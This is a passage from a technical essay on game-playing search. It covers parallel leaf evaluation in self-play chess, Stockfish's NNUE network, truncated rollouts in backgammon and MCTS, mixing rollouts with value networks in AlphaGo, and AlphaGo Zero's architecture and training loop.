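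Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured what parallel leaves cost in a current program. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style chess network with 6.32 million weights for 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics chips. The finished program then played matches with 1,000 simulations per move against Stockfish 13, an older version of the strongest open-source chess program:

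| Leaves evaluated in parallel | Elo rating | Time for the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,823 | about 18 minutes |
| 4 | 2,804 | about 3.6 minutes |
| 16 | 2,778 | about 1.5 minutes |

Using sixteen parallel leaves made the match about eleven times faster and lowered playing strength by an estimated 45 Elo, which is within the margin of error. With only 100 simulations per move, the drop was about 235 Elo. A search that short has few later simulations to correct a bad choice.

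During training, a program can avoid most of this loss by playing hundreds of games at once and taking one leaf from each. This works only while enough games need an evaluation. In one of Braun's tests with 512 games, three quarters of the searches were short and finished early, and the remaining 128 filled only 86 of the 320 places in a batch.

Caching evaluations saved little. Braun had the program store earlier network outputs, but under 1% of requests matched a stored one. In a short test, the program ran slightly faster with the cache switched off.

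### Stockfish's small network

A learned evaluator can average well under a millisecond per position and still be much slower than a hand-written one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero, which used a learned evaluator, searched 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, which used a hand-written one, searched 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72. Its network and search more than made up for examining almost 900 times fewer positions, although the two programs ran on very different hardware.

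Stockfish's developers then found a way to use a neural network while keeping most of the engine's speed. In August 2020 they added an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, an idea from programs for shogi (Japanese chess). According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the first network learned to predict the scores that moderate-depth searches had given to millions of positions. It runs on ordinary processors and evaluates the leaf positions in an alpha-beta search.

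The network is fast because a chess move changes very little of the board. Its large first layer stores a list of 256 sums for each king. Every piece on the board contributes a set of 256 learned weights that depends on the type of piece, its square and the square of that king. When a piece moves, the program doesn't add everything up again. It subtracts the weights for the old square and adds those for the new one:

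$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{old square}} + w_{\text{new square}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of 256 sums and $w$ is the piece's set of weights. A capture also subtracts the weights of the captured piece. A king move takes more computation because it changes the weights of every piece in that king's list.

For an ordinary move, updating both lists takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. Calculating them from scratch would take about 15,000 with all 30 pieces other than the kings on the board. The program must still compute the remaining layers in full, but they are small. The page *Stockfish NNUE* gives their sizes in the 2020 version as 512×32, 32×32 and 32×1, or about 17,000 multiplications. Judging by its layer sizes, AlphaGo's match policy network needs about 1.4 billion, or 80,000 times as many. Stockfish also saves time by using small whole numbers, because a processor can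 multiply many of them at once.

cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) put Stockfish at about 100 million positions per second with the hand-written formula and 50 million with the network. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, examined about 40,000 with its much larger network. Replacing the formula thus halved Stockfish's speed but still left it 1,250 times faster than Leela.

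More recent speeds are similar per thread. Users who ran Stockfish 17.1's new speed test reported 17 to 19 million positions per second on laptops with 20 to 32 threads. That is one to two microseconds per position on each thread, including the search. AlphaGo's rollout policy took about that long to choose a move, though on older processors and a larger board. Sending each position to a graphics chip and waiting for the result would take longer than evaluating it on the processor.

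Stockfish has also stayed ahead in competition. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), it beat Leela with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses, a lead of about 50 Elo. Leela didn't reach the next season's final, in early 2026, where Stockfish beat a newer program called Reckless by 59 points to 41, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports.

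It is hard to say whether the hardware favoured either side. In the forum discussion *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder quotes the TCEC rules as allowing Stockfish up to 512 processor threads and giving Leela eight high-end graphics cards. Jonathan estimates there that Stockfish's processors are rated at 720 watts and Leela's graphics cards at 4,600 watts, which suggests that Stockfish didn't win through more expensive equipment. The programs also use different searches, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of network size.

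Stockfish's small network also depends on a large one. For version 19, released in September 2026, Stockfish's developers (2026) used a strong Leela network to score hundreds of billions of training positions. The small network learns to approximate these scores before the game, so Stockfish gets some of the large network's accuracy without running it at every leaf.

Even for Stockfish, a larger network is sometimes better than a smaller one. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* describes an older version, used as a processor benchmark, that saved time by using the network only when the position was close and a hand-written formula when one side was clearly winning. Stockfish 16.1 later added a second, smaller network. Version 19 removed it, which made the program stronger in positions where the small network had done badly.

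### Choosing a network size for a fixed budget

A direct test of network size has to keep the search method and the total computation fixed. Lan, Li and colleagues (2019) ran such a test in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, using NoGo, a game on a 9×9 Go board in which captures are illegal and a player without a legal move loses. Multiplying the number of filters by $a$ and the number of layers by $b$ makes a network about $a^2b$ times slower. Their large network had twice as many filters and twice as many blocks of layers as the small one, so each evaluation took about as much computation as eight evaluations by the small network.

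Both networks were trained on the same 200,000 games. With equal computing budgets, the small network reached at most 323 Elo and the large one 472, measured against an established NoGo program. The large network was therefore worth the extra computation per position, even though its search examined only an eighth as many positions. Their average ratings were much closer, at 277 and 309, which suggests that the large network needed a fairly long search to be clearly stronger.

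Lan and colleagues did better still by combining the two networks, giving each half the budget and its own search tree. The small network explored widely, and the large one evaluated the positions the small one's search had visited most. The two trees shared their value estimates. This version reached 527 Elo and beat four networks of intermediate size.

Braun's chess program gives an idea of how much more accurate a slower network has to be. Its rating rose with every increase in search, but by less each time:

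| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

A network that takes twice as long to run halves the number of simulations in the same time. At around 100,000 simulations per move, which Braun estimates would take under five seconds, the slower network is worth using only if it adds more than about 40 Elo at an equal number of simulations. In a search of a few hundred simulations, it would have to add far more. These thresholds are rough because each rating has a margin of about 50 Elo, the two longest searches evaluated leaves in parallel, and a separate test between 200 and 1,600 simulations found a gain of about 81 Elo per doubling.

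The best network size can also change during training. Braun started with a small network, which produced many games with little compute while the program was learning basic chess, and switched to a larger one when progress slowed. Enlarging the network again brought no clear gain within the available time.

Reducing the computation needed for evaluation or search helps only if another step is waiting for the result. Braun trained the program to stop searching early when more simulations seemed unlikely to help. The most aggressive setting skipped about 14% of the search work but shortened the training cycle by only 3%, because most of that search had been running while the program was updating the network.

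## Can rollouts and a learned evaluator be combined?

A program can use both rollouts and a learned evaluator. In a truncated rollout, it plays only the first few moves and then uses the learned evaluator to score the position it has reached. It can also evaluate the same leaf position with both methods and average the results, as AlphaGo did.

### Stopping a rollout early

Suppose a rollout policy plays $m$ moves from a leaf position $s_0$, and the evaluator's output $v_\theta(s_m)$ then takes the place of the final result. With $m = 0$ this is just the learned evaluator, and if $m$ is large enough for the game to end, it is a full rollout. Measure all values from Black's side, and let $\delta_t$ be the change in optimal value caused by the move at time $t$, as in Silver and Tesauro's work on balanced policies. The bias of the truncated rollout is

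$$\mathbb{E}[v_\theta(s_m)] - v^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{m-1}\delta_t\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[v_\theta(s_m) - v^*(s_m)\right]$$

The sum is the effect of imperfect play during the $m$ moves, and the last term is the evaluator's average error at the positions where the rollouts stop. A longer rollout gives the policy more chances to make mistakes, but it also ends nearer the end of the game, where positions are usually easier to evaluate. Because different rollouts stop at different positions, some of the evaluator's errors cancel.

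The variance of a rollout's result grows with the rollout's length. Suppose a position has a policy value of 0.2, each move raises or lowers that value by 0.1 with equal probability, and the evaluator is exact. If rollouts stop after seven moves, the evaluator's output has a variance of 0.07, compared with 0.96 for the final result of a full game. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 then takes 700 truncated rollouts instead of 9,600 full ones. A full game lasts 96 moves on average, so the total work falls from about 920,000 moves to 4,900. But if the evaluator overrates every position by 0.05, the average of those 700 rollouts is also 0.05 too high.

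### Backgammon on a supercomputer

Researchers first measured the benefit of this trade-off in backgammon. *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (Galperin, 1994) described a program that played out many games after each legal move and picked the move that won most often. A learned evaluator chose both sides' moves in these rollouts. The program won 75% of games against the same evaluator without rollouts. Galperin warned that the evaluator must not be "coherently flawed", because if it always overlooks some important strategy, both players will overlook it in every rollout.

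Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, tested the method in backgammon with a range of base players, the programs that choose the moves inside the rollouts. The program rolled out each legal move many times with different dice and played the one with the best average, without building a search tree. A backgammon win is worth 1, 2 or 3 points depending on how complete it is, so values here are in points per game.

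The method needed a great deal of computation. A typical position has about 20 legal moves, whose values often differ by only about 0.01 points. Telling them apart takes at least 10,000 rollouts per move. The program reduced the total number of rollouts to tens of thousands by dropping moves that were very unlikely to be the best, or were so close to the best that the choice hardly mattered. Each rollout took 25 to 30 decisions, so each real move required about a million decisions by the base player. Tesauro and Galperin ran the rollouts in parallel, typically on 16 to 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer.

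They first used fast base players that could finish every game. Three were linear networks, which have no hidden layer and play at a beginner to intermediate level. The opponent in the matches was TD-Gammon 2.1 without lookahead. "Error" is the average number of points lost per decision on about 800 test positions:

| Base player | Match score alone | Match score with rollouts | Error alone | Error with rollouts | Error cut by a factor of | Time per move in matches |
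|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | – | – | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 | – |
| Linear network | −0.52 | −0.01 | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 | 5 s |
| Same network with noise added | −0.65 | −0.02 | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 | 5 s |
| Linear network with extra inputs | −0.32 | +0.04 | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 | 10 s |

With rollouts, the first two networks played about as well as TD-Gammon, and the third was probably slightly better, given a standard error of about 0.02 in the match scores. The noisy network helps test Galperin's warning. Noise made it much weaker than the original, but with rollouts the two scored almost the same in matches. Averaging over rollouts largely cancels random mistakes by both sides, but not a consistent misjudgement.

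TD-Gammon's own network was at least 100 times slower than the linear ones, too slow to play out whole games at a reasonable pace. Tesauro and Galperin therefore stopped its rollouts after 7 steps and used the network's own estimate of the position reached. They did the same after 11 steps with a smaller network of the same type. For each network they tried a thorough version and a quicker one that stopped sampling sooner, both on 32 processors:

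| Network | Rollouts | Error alone | Error with rollouts | Error cut by a factor of | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hidden units | 11 steps, thorough | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 | 25 s |
| 10 hidden units | 11 steps, quick | 0.0152 | 0.00433 | 3.5 | 9 s |
| 80 hidden units (TD-Gammon) | 7 steps, thorough | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 | 65 s |
| 80 hidden units (TD-Gammon) | 7 steps, quick | 0.0120 | 0.00269 | 4.5 | 18 s |

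Every truncated version made smaller errors than the best player with full rollouts. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the world's best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per decision on these positions, which would make all four versions superhuman.

But the "correct" answers for the test positions came from rollouts by TD-Gammon. As Tesauro and Galperin point out, this makes the result for the 80-unit network suspect, because the same network was used to choose the moves and to score them. If it misjudges some type of position, its rollouts and the "correct" answers may contain the same mistake. The results for the 10-unit network are better evidence, though that network had the same input features as TD-Gammon and may misjudge some of the same positions. The estimate for human players has a similar problem, because a human who correctly disagreed with TD-Gammon would lose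 marks.

The tables also don't separate the effect of truncation from that of a better network, because the paper gives no results for full rollouts with the larger networks. Tesauro and Galperin write that truncation makes decisions somewhat worse, presumably because the network's estimates are biased, but that the loss is small in at least some cases. Truncated rollouts run at least ten times faster, which makes it practical to use a stronger base player.

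### Why a better base player may gain more

Rollouts tended to reduce the errors of stronger base players by a larger factor. Tesauro and Galperin suggest a link to policy iteration, which alternates between measuring the value of a policy and switching to the moves with the best values. Choosing a move by rollouts performs one round of policy iteration for the current position. Policy iteration can converge faster as it approaches the best policy, so one round might help a strong player proportionally more than a weak one.

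Dimitri Bertsekas developed a general account of truncated rollout, in which a program considers all its options for one or more steps, follows a fixed base policy for some further steps, and adds an approximate value for the state it reaches. He interprets the choice among options as one step of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated correction. Here the equation is the one that defines the optimal value, and the rollout and final approximation provide the starting point. Near a solution, Newton's method typically leaves an error proportional to the square of the previous one, so halving the starting error cuts the remaining error to a quarter.

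This would explain the trend in backgammon, but the data are limited. The noisy linear network gained more than the stronger original, and the two largest reductions came from truncated rollouts with more thorough sampling.

Bertsekas also explains why extending a rollout can take less computation than searching deeper: each extra rollout step adds one decision, while each extra step of full lookahead multiplies the number of positions. As with lookahead, extra steps are guaranteed to reduce the effect of the evaluator's error only when later rewards are discounted. In games without a discount, a longer rollout helps only if the evaluator is more accurate at the later positions.

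### Stopping early inside a tree search

Tesauro and Galperin looked only one move ahead, but truncating rollouts also works in MCTS. Lorentz (2015), in *Early Playout Termination in MCTS*, tried it in programs for the board games Amazons, Breakthrough and Havannah. The evaluation functions were hand-coded, so these experiments don't test truncation with a learned evaluator.

In all three games, the best stopping point was after about four or five random moves. For the Breakthrough program, Lorentz reports these results:

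| Random moves before evaluation | Games won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 6 | 27% |
| 12 | 10% |

(The best setting probably scores below 50% because it was facing an identical program that had the better side of the board.)

Lorentz explains the optimum as a compromise. A few random moves bring the position closer to the end of the game, where the evaluation is more reliable, but too many lead to a position that has little to do with the original one. To see how much the first few moves matter, Lorentz compared the choices of the one-move and four-move versions over hundreds of games. They disagreed about 12 times in a typical game of 55 moves, while two copies of the four-move version disagreed 7 times. The extra disagreements, about five per game, were mostly small inaccuracies rather than blunders.

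The programs recorded only who was ahead, which worked better than recording the size of the evaluation. This may help explain why stopping after one move was worse. Without any random moves, a tiny advantage and a winning one would both count as +1. A few random moves overturn a tiny advantage in some rollouts but rarely a large one, so the average shows how secure the lead is. This averaging is less necessary with a value network, because an output of +0.1 or +0.9 already distinguishes a small advantage from a large one.

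Surprisingly, the best rollout length was about the same in Havannah, where Lorentz considered the evaluation function undependable, as in Amazons, where it was mature. But the Amazons program won 80% of games against its minimax predecessor and then won five Computer Olympiads, while the Havannah program won only about 60% against its earlier version. Making the random moves smarter did not help in any of the games, probably because so few were left. The Amazons evaluation also strongly favoured the player to move, so the program stopped each rollout after either four or five moves, whichever made it the same player's turn every time.

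Lorentz's later retrospective, *Ten Years of Programming MCTS in a Number of Different Games*, reports that several groups developed early stopping independently around the same time. Some programs stop a rollout when a condition is met instead of after a fixed number of moves. A Chinese dark chess program, described in the same 2015 conference volume as Lorentz's experiments, ended a rollout once the outcome looked likely and won 60% of games against the version without this rule. *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations* describes another variant, which runs a small alpha-beta search at the stopping point, making the evaluation more accurate but slower.

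### Averaging two estimates

AlphaGo's designers saw their method as a relative of truncated rollouts. A value network applied directly to a leaf position is a rollout truncated after zero moves, and AlphaGo averaged it with a full rollout:

$$V(s) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s) + \lambda z$$

Here $v_\theta(s)$ is the value network's output, $z$ is the result of a rollout by the fast policy, and $\lambda$ is the mixing parameter. Silver and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

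The benefit depends on how similar the two errors are. Let $e_v$ be the network's error and $e_r$ the error of the rollout estimate. The weights add up to 1, so the true value cancels and the error of the mixture is $(1-\lambda)e_v + \lambda e_r$. Suppose both errors average zero over many positions, with standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_r$ and correlation $\rho$. Squaring the mixture's error and taking the expectation gives

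$$\text{MSE} = (1-\lambda)^2\sigma_v^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_r^2 + 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\rho\,\sigma_v\sigma_r$$

If both errors are 0.2, their correlation is 0.3 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the mean squared error is $0.01 + 0.01 + 0.006 = 0.026$. The typical error therefore falls from 0.2 to about 0.16. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma_v^2 - \rho\,\sigma_v\sigma_r}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_r^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_v\sigma_r}$$

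This lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if $\rho$ is smaller than the ratio of the smaller error to the larger one. A less accurate estimate can therefore still improve a more accurate one, but only if its errors are different enough and its weight is small enough:

| Network error | Rollout error | Correlation | Error with equal weights | Best λ | Error with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
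| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.196 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the rollouts' errors are typically twice as large as the network's, weighting the two equally gives a worse estimate than the network alone, even when the correlation between their errors is as low as 0.3. At that correlation, the best weighting has an error only about 2% lower than the network's.

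A single rollout has an error of about 1, which would seem to make it useless in such an average. But AlphaGo kept separate totals for the two methods and combined them only when it scored a move:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{W_v(s,a)}{N_v(s,a)} + \lambda\,\frac{W_r(s,a)}{N_r(s,a)}$$

$W_v$ is the sum of the $N_v$ network outputs below the move, and $W_r$ is the sum of the $N_r$ rollout results. AlphaGo never sent the same leaf position to the value network twice, but each new visit added another rollout. After thousands of rollouts, almost all the sampling noise is gone, so the relevant $\sigma_r$ is mostly the bias of the rollout policy.

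### AlphaGo's tournament of variants

Silver and colleagues tested the mixture by switching off parts of AlphaGo and running a tournament between the resulting versions and several other Go programs. Each version had 5 seconds per move on a machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips. In the versions without the policy network, a simple pattern-based policy supplied the prior probabilities:

| Leaf evaluation | Elo with policy network | Elo without policy network |
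|---|---|---|
| Rollouts and value network (λ = 0.5) | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Rollouts only (λ = 1) | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value network only (λ = 0) | 2,177 | 1,655 |

The mixture was the strongest in both columns. With the policy network, it was 474 Elo ahead of rollouts alone and 713 ahead of the value network alone. Even the value-only version was stronger than Crazy Stone, the best commercial program in the tournament, which was rated 1,929 Elo.

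Rollouts alone were 239 Elo stronger than the value network alone when the search used the policy network, but 198 Elo weaker when it did not.

Elo ratings combine results against all opponents, so the direct matches are worth checking too:

| Match | Win rate of the first version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With policy network: both vs value only | 99% | 95–100% |
| With policy network: both vs rollouts only | 95% | 93–96% |
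| With policy network: rollouts only vs value only | 61% | 52–69% |
| Without policy network: both vs value only | 71% | 36–92% |
| Without policy network: both vs rollouts only | 100% | 82–100% |
| Without policy network: value only vs rollouts only | 78% | 45–94% |

The mixture clearly leads when the search uses the policy network. Without the policy network, the direct results are much less certain, and neither the mixture's win over the value network nor the reversed ranking of the single methods is statistically reliable.

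Rollouts alone beat the value network alone in 61% of games, although a lead of 239 Elo should mean about 80%. The larger rating gap comes from games against other programs, especially when the opponent started with four free stones. Against Crazy Stone with this handicap, the mixture won 77%, rollouts alone 53% and the value network alone 12%. The value network probably did badly because it was trained on games with an even start. If it rates every move in a heavily handicapped position as almost certain to lose, its outputs are all close to −1 and give the search little help in choosing between moves.

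### Are the two methods complementary?

Silver and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. The value network estimates the results of games between players that are strong but too slow to use in rollouts, while rollouts give exact scores for finished games between weaker players. In the error formula, this means the two methods' errors are correlated weakly enough for their average to have a lower error than either method alone.

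A mixture that beat only rollouts or only the value network wouldn't show this. If the value network were more accurate and the rollouts contributed nothing useful, a mixture would still beat rollouts alone, because half its weight would be on the better estimate. The explanation therefore also depends on the less fair comparison, the one with the value network alone.

The value-only version left most of its CPU capacity idle because it ran no rollouts. It had the same GPUs as the mixture, two for the policy network and six for the value network, so adding rollouts took almost no computing capacity away from the networks. The mixture was therefore a sensible use of that machine, but this doesn't show that it would be worth buying CPUs to run rollouts.

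With the policy network, the rollout-only version had a different advantage, because all eight of its graphics chips ran that network, compared with two in each of the other versions that used it. Without the policy network, the value-only version had eight chips for the value network, while the rollout-only version used none. In both columns, the single method that made better use of the graphics chips won, so the reversal may reflect hardware more than the accuracy of either method.

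AlphaGo's search settings also suited rollouts. The program normally added a position to the tree only after 40 visits to the move leading there. Each of those visits produced a new rollout result, but a value network that evaluates each position once adds no information on repeated visits to the same leaf. The exploration bonus also used the number of rollouts as its visit count. Silver and colleagues list a single set of parameters and don't say whether they adjusted them for the versions without rollouts. The later success of AlphaGo Zero suggests that a value-only program with its own settings might have come much closer to the mixture in strength.

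Hardware probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In AlphaGo's scaling tests, reducing the mixed version from eight graphics chips to two lowered its rating by 152 Elo, far less than the 713 Elo gap between the mixture and the value network alone. It is unknown how much of the rest came from the search settings.

The results fit Silver and colleagues' explanation but don't establish it. A direct test would compare the mixture's accuracy with each method's on the same positions. They had the data for this, because they measured how well the value network and rollouts predicted the results of human games, but they published only the separate errors, not the error of the average or the correlation. They also tried only three values of $\lambda$ in the tournament (0, 0.5 and 1), so another value might work better than 0.5.

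### When an average helps and when it doesn't

The Go program CGI provides a clearer example of how the two methods can compensate for each other. Wu and colleagues consider a game with a komi of 6.5 and a value network trained for 7.5. Suppose Black can finish 7 points ahead on the board, which wins at 6.5 but loses at 7.5. The network then gives every move a winning chance near zero. The rollouts use the real komi, so their estimates still differ between moves. If they give the right move a 60% chance and a mistake 30%, averaging these with the network's values gives about 30% and 15%, which are far too low but still rank the right move first.

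Wu and colleagues tested how much the wrong komi mattered in practice, using 2,630 human games that had ended with exactly this margin. Starting ten moves before the end, a program using its network's output for the correct komi played against one using the output for 7.5. The first program won only 51.5% of games (±1.2 points). Wu and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to the rollouts, which both programs used, but they didn't repeat the test without rollouts. Many of the positions may also have no longer depended on the komi because of the original players' mistakes.

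Averaging can even make one error cancel another. After DeepZenGo lost to Mi Yuting, its co-author Hideki Kato suggested running the rollouts with a komi of 5.5, so that their average with a network trained for 7.5 would roughly match the real komi of 6.5. In the error formula, this gives the two errors a negative correlation, and they would cancel completely if they had equal sizes, equal weights and a correlation of −1. But the komi may not have been DeepZenGo's only problem. In the mailing-list thread *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting* (2017), Paweł Morawiecki writes that the program once estimated its chance of winning at 84% when professionals already thought it was 2 to 3 points behind, which is more than a one-point komi error would explain.

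Wu and colleagues also used a weight of 0.5 for CGI's leaf evaluations, but they didn't compare it with either method alone. They did compare single and mixed estimates for a different purpose. Go programs that maximise their winning chances can play carelessly when far ahead or behind, and one remedy is to pretend that the komi is different so that the game looks closer. To choose the adjustment, CGI estimated the final score from rollouts, from its network's predictions of who would own each point, or from an average of the two. It then played 250 handicap games at each level against an older version of itself:

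| Source of the score estimate | 1 stone | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 74.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| Rollouts | 76.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| Network | 77.6% | 54.0% | 31.6% | 20.4% |
| Average of both | 74.4% | 49.2% | 34.0% | 12.8% |

The average did worse than rollouts alone at every handicap and was barely better than no adjustment. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but the pattern doesn't support mixing. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two estimates may conflict. The result shows that averaging two useful estimates doesn't automatically improve play, though it isn't a test of leaf evaluation.

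They also found that the network's estimates of the chance of winning changed sharply with the komi, while those from rollouts changed much less. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee equal influence. If the network's values for two moves differ by 0.4 and the rollout values differ by 0.1 in the opposite direction, the equally weighted average favors the move with the higher network value.

A comparison like AlphaGo's has been published for a very different task, though apparently not for any other Go program. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) describes a program that completes small tasks on web pages by clicking and typing, using screenshots as input. On 12 difficult tasks, its tree search scored 74.2 out of 100 with rollouts alone, 57.4 with a value network alone and 78.3 with a mixture. The mixture gave the rollouts a weight of 0.9, in line with the rule that the less accurate estimate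 should count for less. The network helped mostly in long tasks, where rollouts often failed to reach a successful end. These tasks have no opponent, so a successful rollout proves that a solution exists, whereas a won rollout in Go does not prove that the player can force a win.

### Changing the weight as the network learns

The best weight also changes during training, because a new network's outputs are close to random. Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, used rollouts to get an AlphaZero-style program through this stage. In one version, the weight on rollouts in training round $i$ was

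$$w_i = 1 - \frac{i}{5}$$

so it fell from 1 to 0 over the first five rounds, after which the program used only its network. They tested several such methods on 6×6 versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, a game about placing four stones in a row. According to Wang, Preuss and Plaat, a weighted combination always improved performance. That combination also included RAVE, a technique that gives a move credit whenever it appears later in a simulation, so the gain doesn't come from rollouts alone.

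Rollouts can also be mixed with an estimate that needs no trained network. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) mixes the ordinary rollout estimate with a "doubly robust" one, a type of estimate borrowed from methods that judge one policy using data from another. The doubly robust estimate uses values that the search computes itself by averaging the rewards from the positions one move ahead, with weights that depend on the policy under evaluation. The mixture should be more reliable than rollouts alone as long as the errors in the estimated move values are small compared with the variance of the rollouts. The paper proves that the mixture remains an unbiased estimate of the policy's value, $v^p$. This solves only part of the problem for a game program, because $v^p$ itself can be far from $v^*$ when the policy plays badly.

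## Why did AlphaGo Zero and its successors drop rollouts?

AlphaGo played best when it combined rollouts with a value network. AlphaGo Zero, published by DeepMind in October 2017, used no rollouts and was far stronger. By then DeepMind had a much better network, and it wanted a program with no human knowledge of Go beyond the rules. These are good reasons to drop rollouts, but they don't show how much rollouts would still have helped or hurt.

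### Four versions of AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues compared four versions of the program in a tournament with 5 seconds per move:

| Version | Leaf evaluation | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | Value network and rollouts | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | Larger value network and rollouts | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | New combined network and rollouts | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
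| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | New combined network only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are named after the players they beat. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks, and its value network learned from better games. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan's value network on games that the policy network played without search. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind used fast games in which AlphaGo searched before each move, and repeated the process several times.

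Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. It had the same network design and training algorithm as Zero, but its training started from human games, and it kept Lee's rollouts and handcrafted input features. Silver and colleagues don't say how much weight the rollouts had in its evaluations.

The biggest improvement, 1,119 Elo, came between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, which both used rollouts. DeepMind had also cut the hardware to four TPUs before it dropped rollouts. AlphaGo Zero gained only 327 Elo over Master, so removing rollouts does not explain most of the progress after the Lee Sedol match.

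DeepMind trained two instances of AlphaGo Zero. The smaller one beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training. The larger one, whose rating appears in the table, trained for 40 days and beat Master by 89 games to 11. Players had two hours each in both matches. The larger instance's 327-point rating lead over Master predicts a score of about 87%, close to the 89% it achieved.

### What made the new network better

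AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks, each with 12 convolutional layers. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, in which one long stack of layers fed two outputs. The policy output gave a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing, and the value output gave a number between −1 and 1.

The shared stack was a residual network. Each block of two layers computed a correction and added it to the block's input. If no correction was useful, the block could pass its input on almost unchanged, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The stack had 39 layers in the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero and 79 in the larger one.

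Silver and colleagues measured the effect of each change by training four designs on the same 2 million self-play games. Each design used either convolutional or residual layers, and either separate policy and value networks or a single combined network. Each then played with AlphaGo Zero's search at 5 seconds per move. Residual layers added over 600 Elo, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

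Part of the second gain came from speed, because a combined network needs one pass per position instead of two. But in ELF OpenGo, doubling the simulations added only about 200 Elo, so speed probably explains less than half of the gain. Silver and colleagues give more credit to the shared layers, which have to support both predictions and are therefore less likely to overfit to either. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but had a lower value error.

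All four networks played without rollouts, so the total gain of about 1,200 Elo came from the network alone. In the 2016 tournament, adding rollouts to the value network raised the rating by 713 Elo. Ratings from different tournaments aren't exactly comparable, but a better network could plausibly more than make up for the loss of rollouts.

The value output also predicted the results of professional games well, although AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game. The smaller network's squared error on these games was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for a network of the same design trained on human games. (Always answering 0 would give 0.25 on this scale.) The comparison somewhat favours AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind gave the value error only a hundredth of its normal weight when training the other network. AlphaGo Zero's larger network did slightly worse than the smaller one, with an error of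 0.180, so predicting human results is only a rough test of an evaluator.

The AlphaGo Zero paper also lists an error of 0.185 on amateur games for the new network trained on human games, against 0.37 for its 2016 counterpart. The paper reports a quarter of the squared error, so the two errors would be equal on the same scale if the 2016 paper reported half.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and improved by repeating four steps, which ran in parallel:

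1. The best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, using a search of 1,600 simulations for every move.
2. For each position, the program stored the search probabilities, which depend on how many visits each move received. When the game ended, it added the result.
3. A training process updated the network's weights on batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games.
4. After every 1,000 batches, the updated network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55%.

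The network learned by minimising a loss with three terms:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result for the player to move, $v$ is the network's value, $\pi(a)$ is the search probability of move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability the network gave $a$ before the search. The first term fits $v$ to $z$ by ordinary regression. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third penalises large weights $\theta$ to limit overfitting, with $c = 0.0001$.

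Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the search visits them 1,200, 320 and 80 times. Dividing each count by the total gives search probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. Training then raises the network's probability for the first move and lowers the other two, so the next search spends more simulations on the first move from the start.

The program needed randomness to avoid playing the same game repeatedly. It added noise to the move probabilities at the root of each search. For the first 30 moves, it chose moves with probability proportional to their visit counts, and after that it always played the most visited move.

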